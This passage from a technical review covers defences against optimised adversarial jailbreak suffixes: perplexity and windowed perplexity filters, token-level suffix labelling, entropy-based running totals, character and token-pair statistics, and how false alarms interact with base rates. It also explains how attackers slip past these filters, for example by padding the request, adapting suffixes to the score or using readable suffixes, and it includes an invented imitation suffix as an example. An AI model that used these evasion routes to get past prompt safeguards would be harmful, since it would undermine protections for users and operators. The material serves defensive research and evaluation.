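DRIFT's errors grew unevenly. Between 2023 and 2024, its misses rose from 4.7% to 6.6% and its false alarms from 4.0% to 8.8%. Misses probably rose because 67 of the 148 families first appear in the 2024 data. DRIFT missed 14.4% of names from the 83 families absent from its training data, fewer than the three rivals in that comparison. Some of the later families produce pronounceable names such as vutotoid, which fall between random strings and real words.

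Lee and colleagues blame the false alarms on new naming habits, which is plausible, since about a third of the entries in a list of the top million sites change within a year. But some of the jump in false alarms may come from a different mix of sites in their data. Alexa's list, one of the two they used for normal names, ended in 2022, and the number of normal names they collected fell from 15.6 million for 2022 to 1.9 million for 2024.

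Retraining helps for a while. Detectors trained on data from 2023 had low error rates at first but got noticeably worse within one or two years. Lee and colleagues got better results with less computation by briefly training the existing model each year on only that year's names. They updated only DRIFT's final classification layers, and it still had the best F1 score in every test year. Both approaches require correctly labelled names from the new families, which usually means finding the malware and reverse-engineering its algorithm first.

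## Perplexity filters on prompts

The gibberish detector's table of letter pairs accounts for only one preceding character. A perplexity filter replaces the table with a language model, which uses all the preceding text, so even a common word gets a low probability where it makes no sense.

### From token probabilities to perplexity

The model gives each token xᵢ in a prompt a probability p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). The negative natural logarithm of this probability is the token's surprise in nats. A probability of 1 in 20 is a surprise of 3 nats, and 1 in 8,103 is a surprise of 9. The perplexity of a prompt with n tokens is the exponential of the average surprise:

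PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

The exponent is the same cross-entropy used in the domain filters, but computed over tokens instead of letters, with a language model as the reference. The exponential converts this average into a number of equally likely choices, so a perplexity of 20 means that the model predicts the text about as well, on average, as if it picked each token at random from 20 options.

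A prompt's perplexity depends on the model used to measure it, so a threshold that suits one model may be far too high or too low for another. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* notes that the way a model splits text into tokens directly affects its perplexity. If one model treats "studying" as a single token and another splits it into "study" and "ing", the second averages the word's surprise over two tokens, and the "ing" adds little because it is easy to predict. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) lists this lack of comparability between models among perplexity's drawbacks.

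A language model computes token probabilities whenever it processes a prompt, so a perplexity filter that uses the same model may need almost no extra computation, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), a Google DeepMind study of attacks hidden in text that a model retrieves, such as emails. A filter with its own language model has to run that model on every prompt.

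### How a long request hides a suffix

Suppose a prompt has 80 ordinary tokens with an average surprise of 3 nats, followed by a 20-token suffix with an average of 9. Measured separately, the ordinary tokens have a perplexity of e^3, or about 20, and the suffix has a perplexity of e^9, or about 8,103. The whole prompt has a total surprise of 80 × 3 + 20 × 9 = 420 nats, or 4.2 nats per token, so its perplexity is e^4.2, or about 67, which is no higher than that of many harmless prompts.

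Windowed perplexity avoids this dilution. The filter splits the prompt into short windows, computes the perplexity of each and uses the highest as the score. The table compares this score with whole-prompt perplexity for the same suffix after requests of different lengths, using 10-token windows.

| Ordinary tokens before the suffix | Average surprise (nats) | Whole-prompt perplexity | Highest window |
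|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.00 | 1,097 | 8,103 |
| 20 | 6.00 | 403 | 8,103 |
| 80 | 4.20 | 67 | 8,103 |
| 400 | 3.29 | 27 | 8,103 |
| 980 | 3.12 | 23 | 8,103 |

With a threshold of 1,000, the whole-prompt filter would catch this suffix only if the request before it had 10 tokens or fewer. An attacker could get past the filter by writing a longer request, without changing the suffix.

The window length matters too. A 20-token window that covers the last 10 tokens of the request and the first 10 of a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 403, because the ordinary tokens lower it. With 10-token windows, at least one always lies entirely inside the suffix. But short windows are noisier. A normal prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 100 of them, and a single product code or foreign phrase may be enough for a false alarm.

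### A threshold of 1,000 and a second number

A month after Zou and colleagues published their suffix search, Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, tested whole-prompt perplexity on the attack prompts it produces. They generated 1,407 of these prompts with the published code and added 79 human-written jailbreaks. They also collected about 175,000 normal prompts from seven public datasets, which include questions about reference texts, instructions used to train chatbots, Python tasks and the human side of conversations with GPT-4. They calculated perplexity with GPT-2, an open language model from 2019.

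In an early version of the study, nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. The generated prompts with low perplexity were the search's starting prompts, which did not work as attacks when Alon and Kamfonas tried them. The best single threshold was 997, with an F2 score of 87.2%. Like F1, F2 combines the detection rate and precision, but it gives more weight to the detection rate.

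False alarms were the main difficulty. Alon and Kamfonas give no false alarm rate, but they describe false alarms as a significant problem for a plain perplexity threshold. Their data contained roughly 125 normal prompts for each generated attack, so a filter that flagged 1% of the normal prompts would have raised more false alarms than there were attacks.

They therefore added the prompt's length in tokens as a second input. Perplexity is least reliable for very short prompts, because the model has little context and one unusual word can dominate the average. Some one-word prompts in their data, such as "Hi" and "continue", had no perplexity because GPT-2 scores a token only if another one precedes it. The generated attacks were mostly between 30 and 60 tokens long. A classifier given both numbers can flag a perplexity of 1,500 in a 45-token prompt but accept it in a five-token prompt.

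Alon and Kamfonas trained a classifier that builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It raised the F2 score to 94.2%. They write that no generated attack escaped detection, but their results table lists four that did.

The handwritten jailbreaks are harder to filter because they are ordinary prose. *Detecting out of distribution text with surprisal and entropy*, a post on the forum LessWrong that repeated these measurements, found that most of them had a perplexity between 20 and 60. Most prompts from SQuAD, one of the normal datasets, scored between 10 and 90, so no perplexity threshold can separate them from the jailbreaks.

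### Is the link between length and perplexity an artefact?

When Alon and Kamfonas plotted their generated attacks on logarithmic axes, the points formed a sloping band in which longer prompts had lower perplexity. The LessWrong post calls this a power law, a term that Alon and Kamfonas don't use, and argues that the pattern comes from the averaging in the perplexity formula. If every prompt combines a predictable request of varying length with an unpredictable suffix of nearly fixed length, longer prompts will have lower perplexity even if all the suffixes are equally unpredictable.

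To test this, the post's author simulated prompts. Their requests averaged 14.5 tokens with a perplexity of 10, and their suffixes averaged 28 tokens with a perplexity of 25,000. The simulated points lay almost exactly on top of the real ones.

The algebra supports the argument. Let a be the average surprise of the request, b that of the suffix, s the length of the suffix and n the length of the whole prompt. Then

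log PPL = a + s(b − a)/n

This is exact if b is the surprise of the suffix after the model has read the request, because the request comes first and the suffix can't affect its probabilities. The post presents it as an approximation that holds if the request has little influence on the probabilities in the suffix, but that assumption is needed only to give all suffixes the same b.

With the simulation's values, the formula becomes log PPL = 2.30 + 219/n. A prompt of average length, 42.5 tokens, has a perplexity of about 1,730. The perplexity falls below 1,000 when the request is longer than 19 tokens, which is true of roughly one request in ten in the simulation.

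The formula also shows that the relationship isn't a power law, which would be a straight line on logarithmic axes. The slope on those axes is −219/n, or about −6 for a prompt of 35 tokens, −4 for one of 60 and −1 for one of 200. Over the narrow range of lengths that Alon and Kamfonas used, points scattered around this curve seem to follow a nearly straight line. The post's own collection of attacks extends to almost 2,000 tokens, with a steep slope for short prompts and a shallow one for long prompts. The post treats these as two populations, but the formula predicts a gradual flattening even if the attacks don't differ. It also predicts a perplexity of about 12 for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, against 10 for the request alone, which fits the post's observation that attacks of this length are hard to distinguish from the same requests without a suffix.

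So the objection is right about the shape of the band, but it doesn't account for the difference between the two parts of the prompt. The perplexities of 10 and 25,000 are inputs to the simulation, not results of it, and the suffixes were extremely improbable text.

The objection does raise doubts about the classifier. Alon and Kamfonas trained it on attacks with one-sentence requests, so the combination of length and perplexity it learned to detect depends partly on those requests. If an attacker put the same suffix after a 50-token request, the prompt's perplexity would be about 166, well below that of any working attack in the training data and much closer to that of normal text.

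### Whole prompts and windows on the same attacks

Jain and colleagues compared whole-prompt and windowed filters. Each of their five models scored the prompts it received, so the filter needed no separate language model. For the whole-prompt filter, they set the threshold at the highest perplexity that any harmful request in their test set had without a suffix. For the windowed filter, they set it at the highest perplexity of any 10-token window in those same requests.

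Under this rule, a plainly worded harmful request always passes because the filter checks only for the suffix. The model still has to refuse the request.

Both filters caught every suffix from the unmodified search, except that the whole-prompt filter missed 1% of them on ChatGLM. The requests were single sentences, so a 20-token suffix made up more than half of a typical prompt, and dilution made almost no difference. The test therefore shows little about how a whole-prompt filter would perform on a suffix at the end of a long document.

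The average false alarm rates on ordinary instructions, 6.3% for the whole-prompt filter and 8.9% for the windowed one, hide large differences between models:

| Model | False alarms, whole prompt | False alarms, windowed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 11.1% | 14.8% |
| Falcon | 2.7% | 3.9% |
| Guanaco | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| ChatGLM | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| MPT | 7.6% | 7.1% |

Using windows almost tripled the false alarms on Guanaco but slightly reduced them on ChatGLM and MPT. A reduction is possible because each filter has its own threshold. A single odd stretch in one of the harmful requests raises the windowed filter's threshold, so it flags fewer normal prompts. Because the threshold depends on the most extreme of a few hundred short sentences, some of the variation between models may be chance.

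Jain and colleagues suggest that a service could check high-perplexity prompts more closely instead of rejecting them outright. For example, it might paraphrase a flagged prompt before answering it, or use repeated flags to identify malicious users.

The two filters differed much more under Jain and colleagues' adaptive attack. Suffixes made with knowledge of the perplexity score passed the whole-prompt filter almost every time, but the windowed filter in only about 20% of cases. The suffixes also lost much of their effect on the models. Jain and colleagues attributed this to the search methods of 2023, which struggled to find text that was both effective and predictable, and cautioned that better methods might change the result. Later methods did produce suffixes that are both readable and effective.

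### Marking the suffix token by token

A fixed window is a compromise because the defender doesn't know where a suffix starts or how long it is. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2023; published at a workshop in 2025) estimates both by labelling every token in the prompt as normal text or part of a suffix.

The method compares two explanations for each token. If the token is normal text, a language model gives its probability. If it belongs to a suffix, the method assumes that the search picked it uniformly at random from all printable tokens. This is a crude description of the search, but it gives every suffix token the same surprise, u, regardless of context.

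Choosing the better explanation for each token separately would mark every rare name and typing error as an attack. Hu and colleagues therefore look for the labelling of the whole prompt with the lowest total cost:

cost = Σ (surprise of each token under its label) + λ × (number of switches between labels) + μ × (number of suffix labels)

By default, λ is 20 and μ is −1. Marking a strange one-token word in the middle of a sentence as a suffix takes two switches, one in and one out, for a total penalty of 40. The method therefore marks the word only if its surprise under the language model exceeds u by more than 39 nats, which practically never happens. A 20-token suffix at the end of the prompt takes only one switch, so the penalty is 20, or 1 nat per token. The μ term cancels this, so the method marks the suffix whenever its average surprise exceeds u.

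λ determines how much neighbouring tokens affect each token's label. If λ is zero, the method labels each token independently. If it is extremely large, the penalty for switching labels outweighs any gain, so all tokens get the same label and the method becomes a whole-prompt perplexity filter. Values in between let the method find stretches of tokens of any length.

A prompt of 100 tokens has 2^100 possible labellings, but the program can find the lowest-scoring one without trying them all. It goes through the prompt once and records, at each position, the lowest-scoring labelling so far that ends in normal text and the lowest-scoring one that ends in a suffix. At the end, it picks the lower-scoring of the two and traces it back to the start. Computing time grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. A second version of the method uses the same scores to calculate the probability that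 each token belongs to a suffix and the probability that the prompt contains one.

Hu and colleagues tested both versions on 107 harmful requests with a suffix from Zou and colleagues' search and 107 without. Both classified all 214 prompts correctly with each of eight language models. The smallest, a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, runs on an ordinary processor.

They measured how well the method located the suffix by dividing the number of tokens correctly marked as suffix by the number that were either marked or actually part of one. This overlap was 0.88 for the small GPT-2 with the default settings and 0.95 after tuning. It was above 0.99 for the far larger Llama 2 models. The tuning maximised this same overlap, apparently on the same prompts, so the higher figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

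The perfect classification is weak evidence about false alarms, because all the prompts without a suffix were short, grammatical English sentences. Jain and colleagues' filters also passed all requests of this kind but raised many false alarms on ordinary instructions. Hu and colleagues did not test ordinary traffic or suffixes designed to evade their method. They note that it relies on suffixes having high perplexity and forming one continuous stretch. A readable suffix fails the first condition, because its tokens are much easier to predict than tokens picked at random.

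### Surprise compared with expected surprise

A token can be surprising because it is strange or because many different tokens could have come next. After "My name is", any particular name has a low probability. The LessWrong post suggests correcting for this with the next-token entropy:

Hᵢ = −Σ p(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) log p(v | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over all tokens v in the model's vocabulary. This entropy is the expected surprise at that position, calculated from the model's probabilities before the next token appears, whereas single-string entropy is calculated from character counts. If the model had written the text by sampling tokens from these probabilities, surprise and entropy would be equal on average.

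The post's score for each token is the surprise minus the entropy, divided by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. Normal text should score around 0. In the post's sample of attacks, typical values were about −0.2 for tokens in the request and 0.5 for tokens in the suffix, with little overlap. The suffix tokens were improbable even where GPT-2 gave most of the probability to a few candidates. The post does not report detection or false alarm rates for a filter based on this score.

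### A running total in place of a window

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, use the next-token entropy by itself. Their detector first measures the entropy over the system prompt, the fixed instructions that an operator places before every user's message, and takes the median as its baseline. It then reads the user's message and calculates how far the entropy at each token lies above or below this baseline, in units of the typical spread. Call this value Z. The detector keeps a running total W:

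W ← max(0, W + Z)

The detector raises an alarm when the total, W, reaches a threshold. One unusual token raises W briefly before later tokens bring it back down, but a long stretch of moderately raised values keeps pushing it up. The detector estimates where the suffix begins by going back to the last point where W was zero.

They tested it on prompts that a whole-prompt filter could not separate. The 1,012 attack prompts came from five search methods, several of which are designed to produce readable text. For comparison, they selected 1,012 normal prompts whose perplexities had the same spread as those of the attacks from three of the readable-text methods. Six language models scored all the prompts.

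The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal prompt. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. The window column gives the length that worked best for each model.

| Model | Whole prompt | Best window | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
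| Vicuna 13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The results in the first column follow from the choice of normal prompts. The second column shows that measuring perplexity in windows recovers much of the signal even when whole-prompt perplexity carries none. The best window had 1, 10 or 15 tokens depending on the model, and 20-token windows consistently did worse because they averaged the suffix with the text around it.

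The running total also located the suffix better. On Llama 2 7B, 79.6% of the prompts it flagged were attacks flagged inside the suffix, and the rest were normal prompts. It never flagged an attack before the suffix began. For the windowed filters, between 17% and 46% of flagged prompts were flagged only inside the suffix. Part of this gap comes from the fixed grid of windows, since a window that starts before the suffix and ends inside it doesn't count as a hit. The grid can't explain the whole gap, because single-token windows can't straddle the boundary and still reached only 46%, with normal prompts making up 39% of those they flagged.

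Alshaalan and Rodrigues also replaced entropy with surprise, the quantity that perplexity averages, on Llama 2 7B. The running total's F1 score rose from 0.82 to 0.87, while the best fixed window reached 0.74 with surprise. Most of the improvement over windowed perplexity therefore came from adding up the evidence over a stretch of any length, and using entropy instead of surprise reduced that improvement. They kept entropy because the system prompt provides a natural baseline for it.

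## Character and n-gram statistics applied to prompts

A defender could filter prompts without a language model if the statistics used to detect machine-generated domain names also caught optimised suffixes. Character counts would mostly miss these suffixes, because their character frequencies are close to those of ordinary text. Counting pairs of tokens works much better, at least against attackers who haven't adapted.

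### Four strings of equal length

The table gives two scores for each of four 19-character strings. The third string is an invented imitation of an optimised suffix and doesn't work as an attack. The cross-entropy uses the same English letter frequencies as the earlier domain-name examples and ignores case and non-letter characters.

| String | What it is | Entropy (bits) | Cross-entropy (bits per letter) |
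|---|---|---|---|
| pleasesummarisethis | ordinary request | 3.26 | 4.08 |
| for(i=0;i!=n;i++)x= | line of code | 3.54 | 4.76 |
| titleagainMe({Surex | imitation suffix | 3.68 | 4.29 |
| debugmypythonscript | ordinary request | 3.93 | 4.64 |

The imitation suffix has more entropy than "please summarise this" and the code, but less than "debug my python script". Any threshold low enough to catch it would flag that harmless request too. The gaps are also small. If four more letters happened to occur twice, the 0.42-bit gap between the imitation suffix and "please summarise this" would disappear.

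Comparing letter frequencies with those of English doesn't distinguish the imitation suffix from ordinary text. The suffix averages 4.29 bits per letter, close to the 4.18 of English text and well below the 4.73 of facebook. Without its final x, it would average 3.97. The random Conficker name qsqzphbn averages 6.77.

If a token averages five characters, a 20-token suffix has about 100, so its character counts are a better sample than those of an eight-letter domain name. But a larger sample only improves the estimate of the source's entropy, and the source is not far from normal text. Capitals, brackets and other symbols raise the entropy of a suffix, but they also raise the entropy of code, formulas and web addresses. Alshaalan and Rodrigues had much more success with a different measure, a language model's next-token entropy.

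### Normal words in an improbable order

Conficker builds its domain names from individual letters, not from larger units such as words or syllables. A suffix search picks tokens, which are mostly whole words or common parts of words, so the spelling within each token is normal. *Adversarial Suffix Filtering* (2025), which proposes finding the suffix and removing it before the model answers, shows a published example in which whole English words run directly into the endings of longer ones.

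A suffix is unusual at the joins between tokens, but these make up a small share of its letter pairs. A suffix of 20 five-letter tokens has 99 pairs of adjacent characters, and only 19 of them are at joins. Many joins also look normal. The gibberish detector described earlier, which counts letter pairs and drops symbols, would process the imitation suffix as "titleagainmesurex". Its joins are "ea", "nm", "es" and "ex", which all occur in English words, although "nm" is uncommon. In its letter statistics, even an unreadable suffix is therefore more like dutykind, the malware name made of two words, than like qsqzphbn.

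Random strings differ from ordinary text much more when measured by token than by letter. If a suffix's tokens are drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, the size of Llama 2's, their average surprise is at least log 32,000, or 10.4 nats, under any reference model. Ordinary text at 3 nats per token is more than 7 nats lower, a gap of over 10 bits. The gap between random letters and English is 1.4 bits per letter. A real search doesn't draw tokens uniformly, so its suffixes can be less surprising than this, but the margin is wide.

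### Domain-name detectors have not met suffixes

No published work seems to test a DGA detector on optimised suffixes. The nearest work instead uses language models to classify domain names. Sayed, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models for DGA and DNS Exfiltration Detection*, trained language models on normal names and names from 59 malware families. Their model clearly outperformed older text-processing methods, especially on unknown DGAs. The fine-tuned Llama 3 that Lee and colleagues tested did much worse.

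A classifier trained on domain names can't be applied directly to prompts. Each part of a domain name has at most 63 characters, normally letters, digits and hyphens, and case doesn't matter. Prompts have no such length limit and can include spaces, capitals and brackets. Removing the characters that were absent from the classifier's training data would also remove some of what makes an adversarial suffix look strange. A defender would have to train a new classifier of the same kind on prompts.

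Several groups have used character or token statistics to detect prompt attacks. *MoJE* (2024) counts how often each token occurs in a prompt and gives the counts to simple classifiers. It first separates punctuation from words, because some attacks, including suffix attacks, rely on unusual punctuation. *GuardNet* (2026) cites a test by Corll in which a linear classifier trained on short character sequences reached an F1 score of 0.92 on prompt attacks. Prompt Guard 2, a neural network that Meta released to detect such attacks, reached 0.59 on the same prompts.

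*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison. Its classifiers run on ordinary CPUs and use the frequencies of words, word pairs and sequences of three to five characters. A sequence gets more weight if it is frequent in the prompt but rare in the rest of the data. The classifiers also use eight features similar to those in domain-name detectors, such as prompt length, average word length, and the shares of digits, capitals and punctuation.

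They trained and tested the classifiers on 43,523 prompts from nine public collections. When the training and test prompts came from the same collections, the best cheap classifier came within one percentage point of Gemma-2B, a fine-tuned language model, at about a fifth of the cost. It beat Gemma-2B by more than 26 points on prompts with altered spelling, digits in place of letters and invisible characters. When they trained on four collections and tested on the other five, all the cheap classifiers had F1 scores below 0.43. Because 97% of those test prompts were labeled as attacks, scores that low mean the classifiers caught at most about 28% of the attacks. They also labeled 72% of the attacks benign with high confidence, so a system that sends only doubtful cases to a better model would not have rechecked them.

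Woodbridge and colleagues' LSTM failed similarly on some unfamiliar malware families. The failure on held-out prompt collections is weak evidence about suffixes, though, because at least three of the five (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongReject) are lists of harmful requests in plain language with no suffix attached. The good scores are also hard to interpret, because a classifier trained on whole attack prompts can learn the vocabulary of harmful requests or popular jailbreak scripts, and may then flag a prompt without reacting to its suffix.

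### Character classes in agent software

Some developers have built filters for suffixes that need neither training nor a language model. ZeroClaw's *Perplexity Filter (Opt-In)* (2026) describes one for ZeroClaw, a program that connects AI agents to chat services such as Telegram. The filter checks incoming messages before they reach the language model. The source code, in ZeroClaw's *feat(security): add opt-in perplexity adversarial suffix filter*, shows how it works:

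1. It treats the last 64 characters of the message as a possible suffix and everything before them as normal text.
2. It sorts all characters into six classes: lower-case letters, capitals, digits, spaces, punctuation and everything else.
3. In the normal part, it counts how often each class follows each other class, starting every count at one.
4. It computes the perplexity of the last 64 characters under this table.
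5. It blocks the message if the perplexity is at least 18 and punctuation makes up at least 20% of those characters. A separate rule blocks any message that ends with an odd word mixing letters, digits and punctuation.

This is the gibberish detector's method with two changes. The reference model comes from the message itself, so code counts as normal in a message full of code. The table also has only 36 entries, because it doesn't record which letter or digit occurs. It therefore can't distinguish qsqzphbn from facebook, since both are eight lower-case letters.

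The default threshold of 18 looks far too high for such a small table. Guessing evenly among six classes gives a perplexity of 6, so a score of 18 is three times worse than guessing. Text made of words would rarely score that high, because most of its characters are lower-case letters that follow other lower-case letters. Even a solid block of punctuation would score only about 6 if the message before it contained none, because the table would have no data on what follows a punctuation mark and would give all six classes equal probability.

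The developers' own tests illustrate the problem. The filter correctly blocks one message with an invented suffix and passes one ordinary sentence, but only the odd-word rule triggers the block. Perplexity calculated from the published code is about 2.7 for the message with the suffix and about 2.0 for the ordinary sentence. The 2.7 is too low to meet the perplexity condition, and the message also fails the punctuation condition because only 11% of its last 64 characters are punctuation.

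ZeroClaw's filter is off by default. Its developers measured only speed, with a limit of 50 milliseconds for a typical message, and report no detection or false alarm rate. They advise users to raise the perplexity threshold if the filter flags normal messages, and the punctuation threshold if it blocks technical text. *Module perplexity*, a documentation page for the agent program AgentZero, describes a very similar filter, also based on character classes and the share of symbols, and reports no accuracy figures either.

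### The one scanner with published figures

Ayush Singh, an independent developer, has published measurements for a suffix scanner of this general type, part of a Python package called Failure Intelligence Engine that checks prompts in several layers. The scanner looks for a high density of symbols, a low share of letters and a character entropy outside the normal range. Other layers look for known phrases, encoded text and instructions hidden in documents.

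Singh tested the package on 100 prompts with optimised suffixes from JailbreakBench, a public set of attacks, and on 100 normal instructions. A five-layer version flagged 96 of the attacks and 2 of the normal prompts. The larger of two Prompt Guard 2 models flagged 56 of the same attacks and none of the normal prompts. Two false alarms in 100 normal prompts are consistent with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.2% to 7%.

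Singh did not test the suffix scanner alone, so the 96% is the combined result of five layers. A later version added a sixth layer, a classifier that judges the meaning of the prompt. This version caught 278 of 282 attacks of three kinds, including 99 of the 100 with suffixes. Without the suffix scanner, it still caught 271, so at most seven detections depended on the scanner, and the other layers caught at least 92 of the 100 prompts with suffixes. Those layers may have recognised the harmful request in front of the suffix.

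In the post *My LLM Security System Thought Academic Papers Were Hacker Attacks*, Singh ran the scanner on 75 academic, legal and financial texts, and it flagged 54 of them (72%) because of Greek letters, citation brackets and equations. Singh then switched off the more sensitive entropy checks for any text that is at least 65% letters, which reduced the false alarms to 5 of 75. Singh doesn't report how many suffixes the scanner caught after this change. The imitation suffix in the table above is 89% letters, so it would be exempt from those checks.

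### Characters per token

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can be used to score a prompt with little computation and no probabilities. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) divides the number of characters in a prompt by the number of tokens. Most tokenizers build their vocabulary by starting with single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Common words end up as one token each, while a string that was rare in the tokenizer's training text has no token of its own and is split into short pieces.

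They illustrate this with a 613-character passage from a famous speech, which GPT-4o's tokenizer splits into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. After a Caesar cipher moves every letter three places along the alphabet, the passage has the same length but takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token. Single-string entropy would be the same for both versions, as it was when the letters of dutykind moved one place.

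Zychlinski and Kainan took about 20,000 English prompts and encoded each in five ways: with the Caesar cipher, backwards, in binary, in Base64 (a standard way of writing data as letters and digits), and with digits or symbols in place of some letters. For each of four tokenizers, they chose the number of characters per token that best separated the encoded prompts from the originals. These thresholds ranged from 2.69 to 2.92 and classified between 99.7% and 99.9% of the prompts correctly. They seem to have chosen and tested the thresholds on the same prompts, but this can't have inflated the result much, because each threshold is a single number fitted to about 120,000 prompts.

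The characters-per-token score worked on text as short as three tokens, so Zychlinski and Kainan suggest moving a short window along prompts that are only partly encoded, as windowed perplexity does. With only one tokenizer, the method fails on Chinese and Arabic because normal text in these languages, like encoded text, has few characters per token. They add GPT-2's tokenizer as a second check because it splits many non-Latin characters across several tokens, which helps distinguish text in another script from text in a cipher.

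They also computed the prompts' perplexity with three small language models, but it did not clearly separate encoded from normal text. One likely reason is that some encodings are easy to predict once they have begun. For example, each digit in a long binary string has only two possible values.

Zychlinski and Kainan tested encoded text but not optimised suffixes, and there is good reason to expect the filter to do much worse on those. A cipher breaks words into rare letter sequences, whereas a suffix search picks existing tokens, and nothing in the search favours short ones. If a tokenizer splits the imitation suffix into "title", "again", "Me", "({", "Sure" and "x", the suffix averages 3.2 characters per token, which is above all four thresholds. A tokenizer that separates most operators would split the line of code from the same table into about eleven tokens, averaging 1.7 characters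 each. The filter would therefore flag the harmless code and pass the suffix.

### Counting pairs of tokens

The remaining option is to build the gibberish detector's simple table from tokens instead of letters. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues did this in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2025). They counted pairs of neighbouring tokens in about a trillion tokens from Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models, then converted the counts to probabilities in much the same way as the gibberish detector does.

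A table of this kind needs far more text than a table of letter pairs. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens forms about a billion possible pairs, compared with 676 for letters. A trillion tokens of text provides about 1,000 observations per possible pair on average, but a few pairs are extremely common and many never occur. Once the table exists, scoring a prompt takes one lookup per token and no neural network.

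Boreiko and colleagues compute perplexity over windows of eight tokens, long enough that one odd pair doesn't decide the result. Suppose the table gives pairs in ordinary text an average surprise of 5 nats, for a perplexity of about 150. One pair at 15 nats raises its window's average to 6.25 nats and the perplexity to about 520. If all eight pairs are at 12 nats, the perplexity is about 163,000.

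They set the threshold so that 99.9% of normal text passes. At this setting, the success rate of attacks that produce gibberish fell to about zero when the attacker had not adapted to the filter. So the method from the domain-name field catches optimised suffixes once it counts the right units. The false alarm rate of 0.1% isn't comparable with the 6% to 9% measured for perplexity filters with full language models by Jain and colleagues, whose threshold wasn't set on normal prompts.

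A bigram table scores each token using only the one before it, so it can't detect a sentence that is fluent but out of place. However, it is fast and stays the same whichever model it protects, which gave Boreiko and colleagues a fixed standard for comparing attacks. They were also concerned that attacking a filter based on the protected model's own perplexity takes so much computation that a low success rate might only mean the attackers ran out of resources. Adaptive attacks on a lookup table need little computation, so a low success rate is better evidence that the defence holds.

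Their adaptive tests, in which the attacker knows about the table, were much less favourable to the filter. With the threshold set to pass 99.9% of normal text, the strongest attack succeeded 82% of the time on average, compared with 89% without the filter. A stricter threshold, which passes only 95% of normal text, brought the success rate on Llama 2 7B below 25%. But on a service with a million ordinary prompts a day, it would raise the number of daily false alarms from 1,000 to 50,000.

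The 99.9% also depends on the language of the prompt. When Boreiko and colleagues translated a set of ordinary queries, the filter at its original threshold rejected 0.3% in English, 29.0% in German, 68.7% in Finnish and none in Chinese. German and Finnish make up a much smaller part of most training datasets than English. Finnish words also take many different endings, so a tokenizer built mainly on English probably splits them into sequences of short pieces that have low counts in the table.

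Chinese is even further from English, yet the figure is 0%, probably again because of the tokenizer. Llama 2's, for example, has no token for many Chinese characters and represents each of them as three bytes. After the first byte, only 64 values are possible for each of the other two, so a table of pairs can predict them fairly well even if it was built from little Chinese text. The low perplexity would then come from how Chinese characters are encoded and would not show that the queries are normal Chinese.

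## Thresholds, false alarms and normal text that looks random

A defender usually chooses a threshold by scoring a sample of normal text and deciding what share of it the filter may flag. Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold for their table of token pairs so that 99.9% of normal text passed. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* used the same method to set thresholds for windowed perplexity on emails. The filter caught 81% of the unreadable attacks when no false alarms were allowed and 90.5% when 0.5% of normal emails could be flagged. Allowing 1% brought no further gain.

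Very low false alarm rates matter because attacks are rare, but they are hard to measure. If a filter flags none of 1,000 normal texts, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3 divided by the sample size. To show that the rate is below 0.001%, a defender would need to test about 300,000 normal texts without a false alarm.

### Ten suffixes in a million prompts

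Suppose a service receives a million prompts a day, ten of them carry an optimised suffix, and the filter catches all ten. The table shows what share of its alarms are correct at different false alarm rates.

| False alarm rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50,000 | 0.02% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 50% |

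If π is the share of prompts with a suffix, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are right is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

When π is tiny, a better detection rate hardly helps. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, raising d from 50% to 100% only increases the share of alarms that are real attacks from 0.5% to 1%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about systems that look for break-ins on computer networks, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor. With the million prompts, moving from DeepMind's strictest setting to the next one would catch about one more attack a day and raise 5,000 more false alarms.

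The ten is an assumption, and the share of flagged prompts that are really attacks depends heavily on it. Alshaalan and Rodrigues built one of their test streams with 4.2% attacks, because toxic and unsafe inputs make up roughly 3% to 10% of real chat logs. If 4.2% of prompts carried a suffix, about 98% of the prompts flagged by a filter with a 0.1% false alarm rate would be attacks. But most unsafe prompts are requests in plain language, so the share with an optimised suffix is probably far smaller.

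Current safety classifiers have false alarm rates within the range shown in the table. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports rates of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, 0.6% for PromptGuard and 2.2% for OpenAI Moderation on a set of harmless prompts. At those rates, a million harmless prompts would produce 1,000, 6,000 and 22,000 false alarms, respectively.

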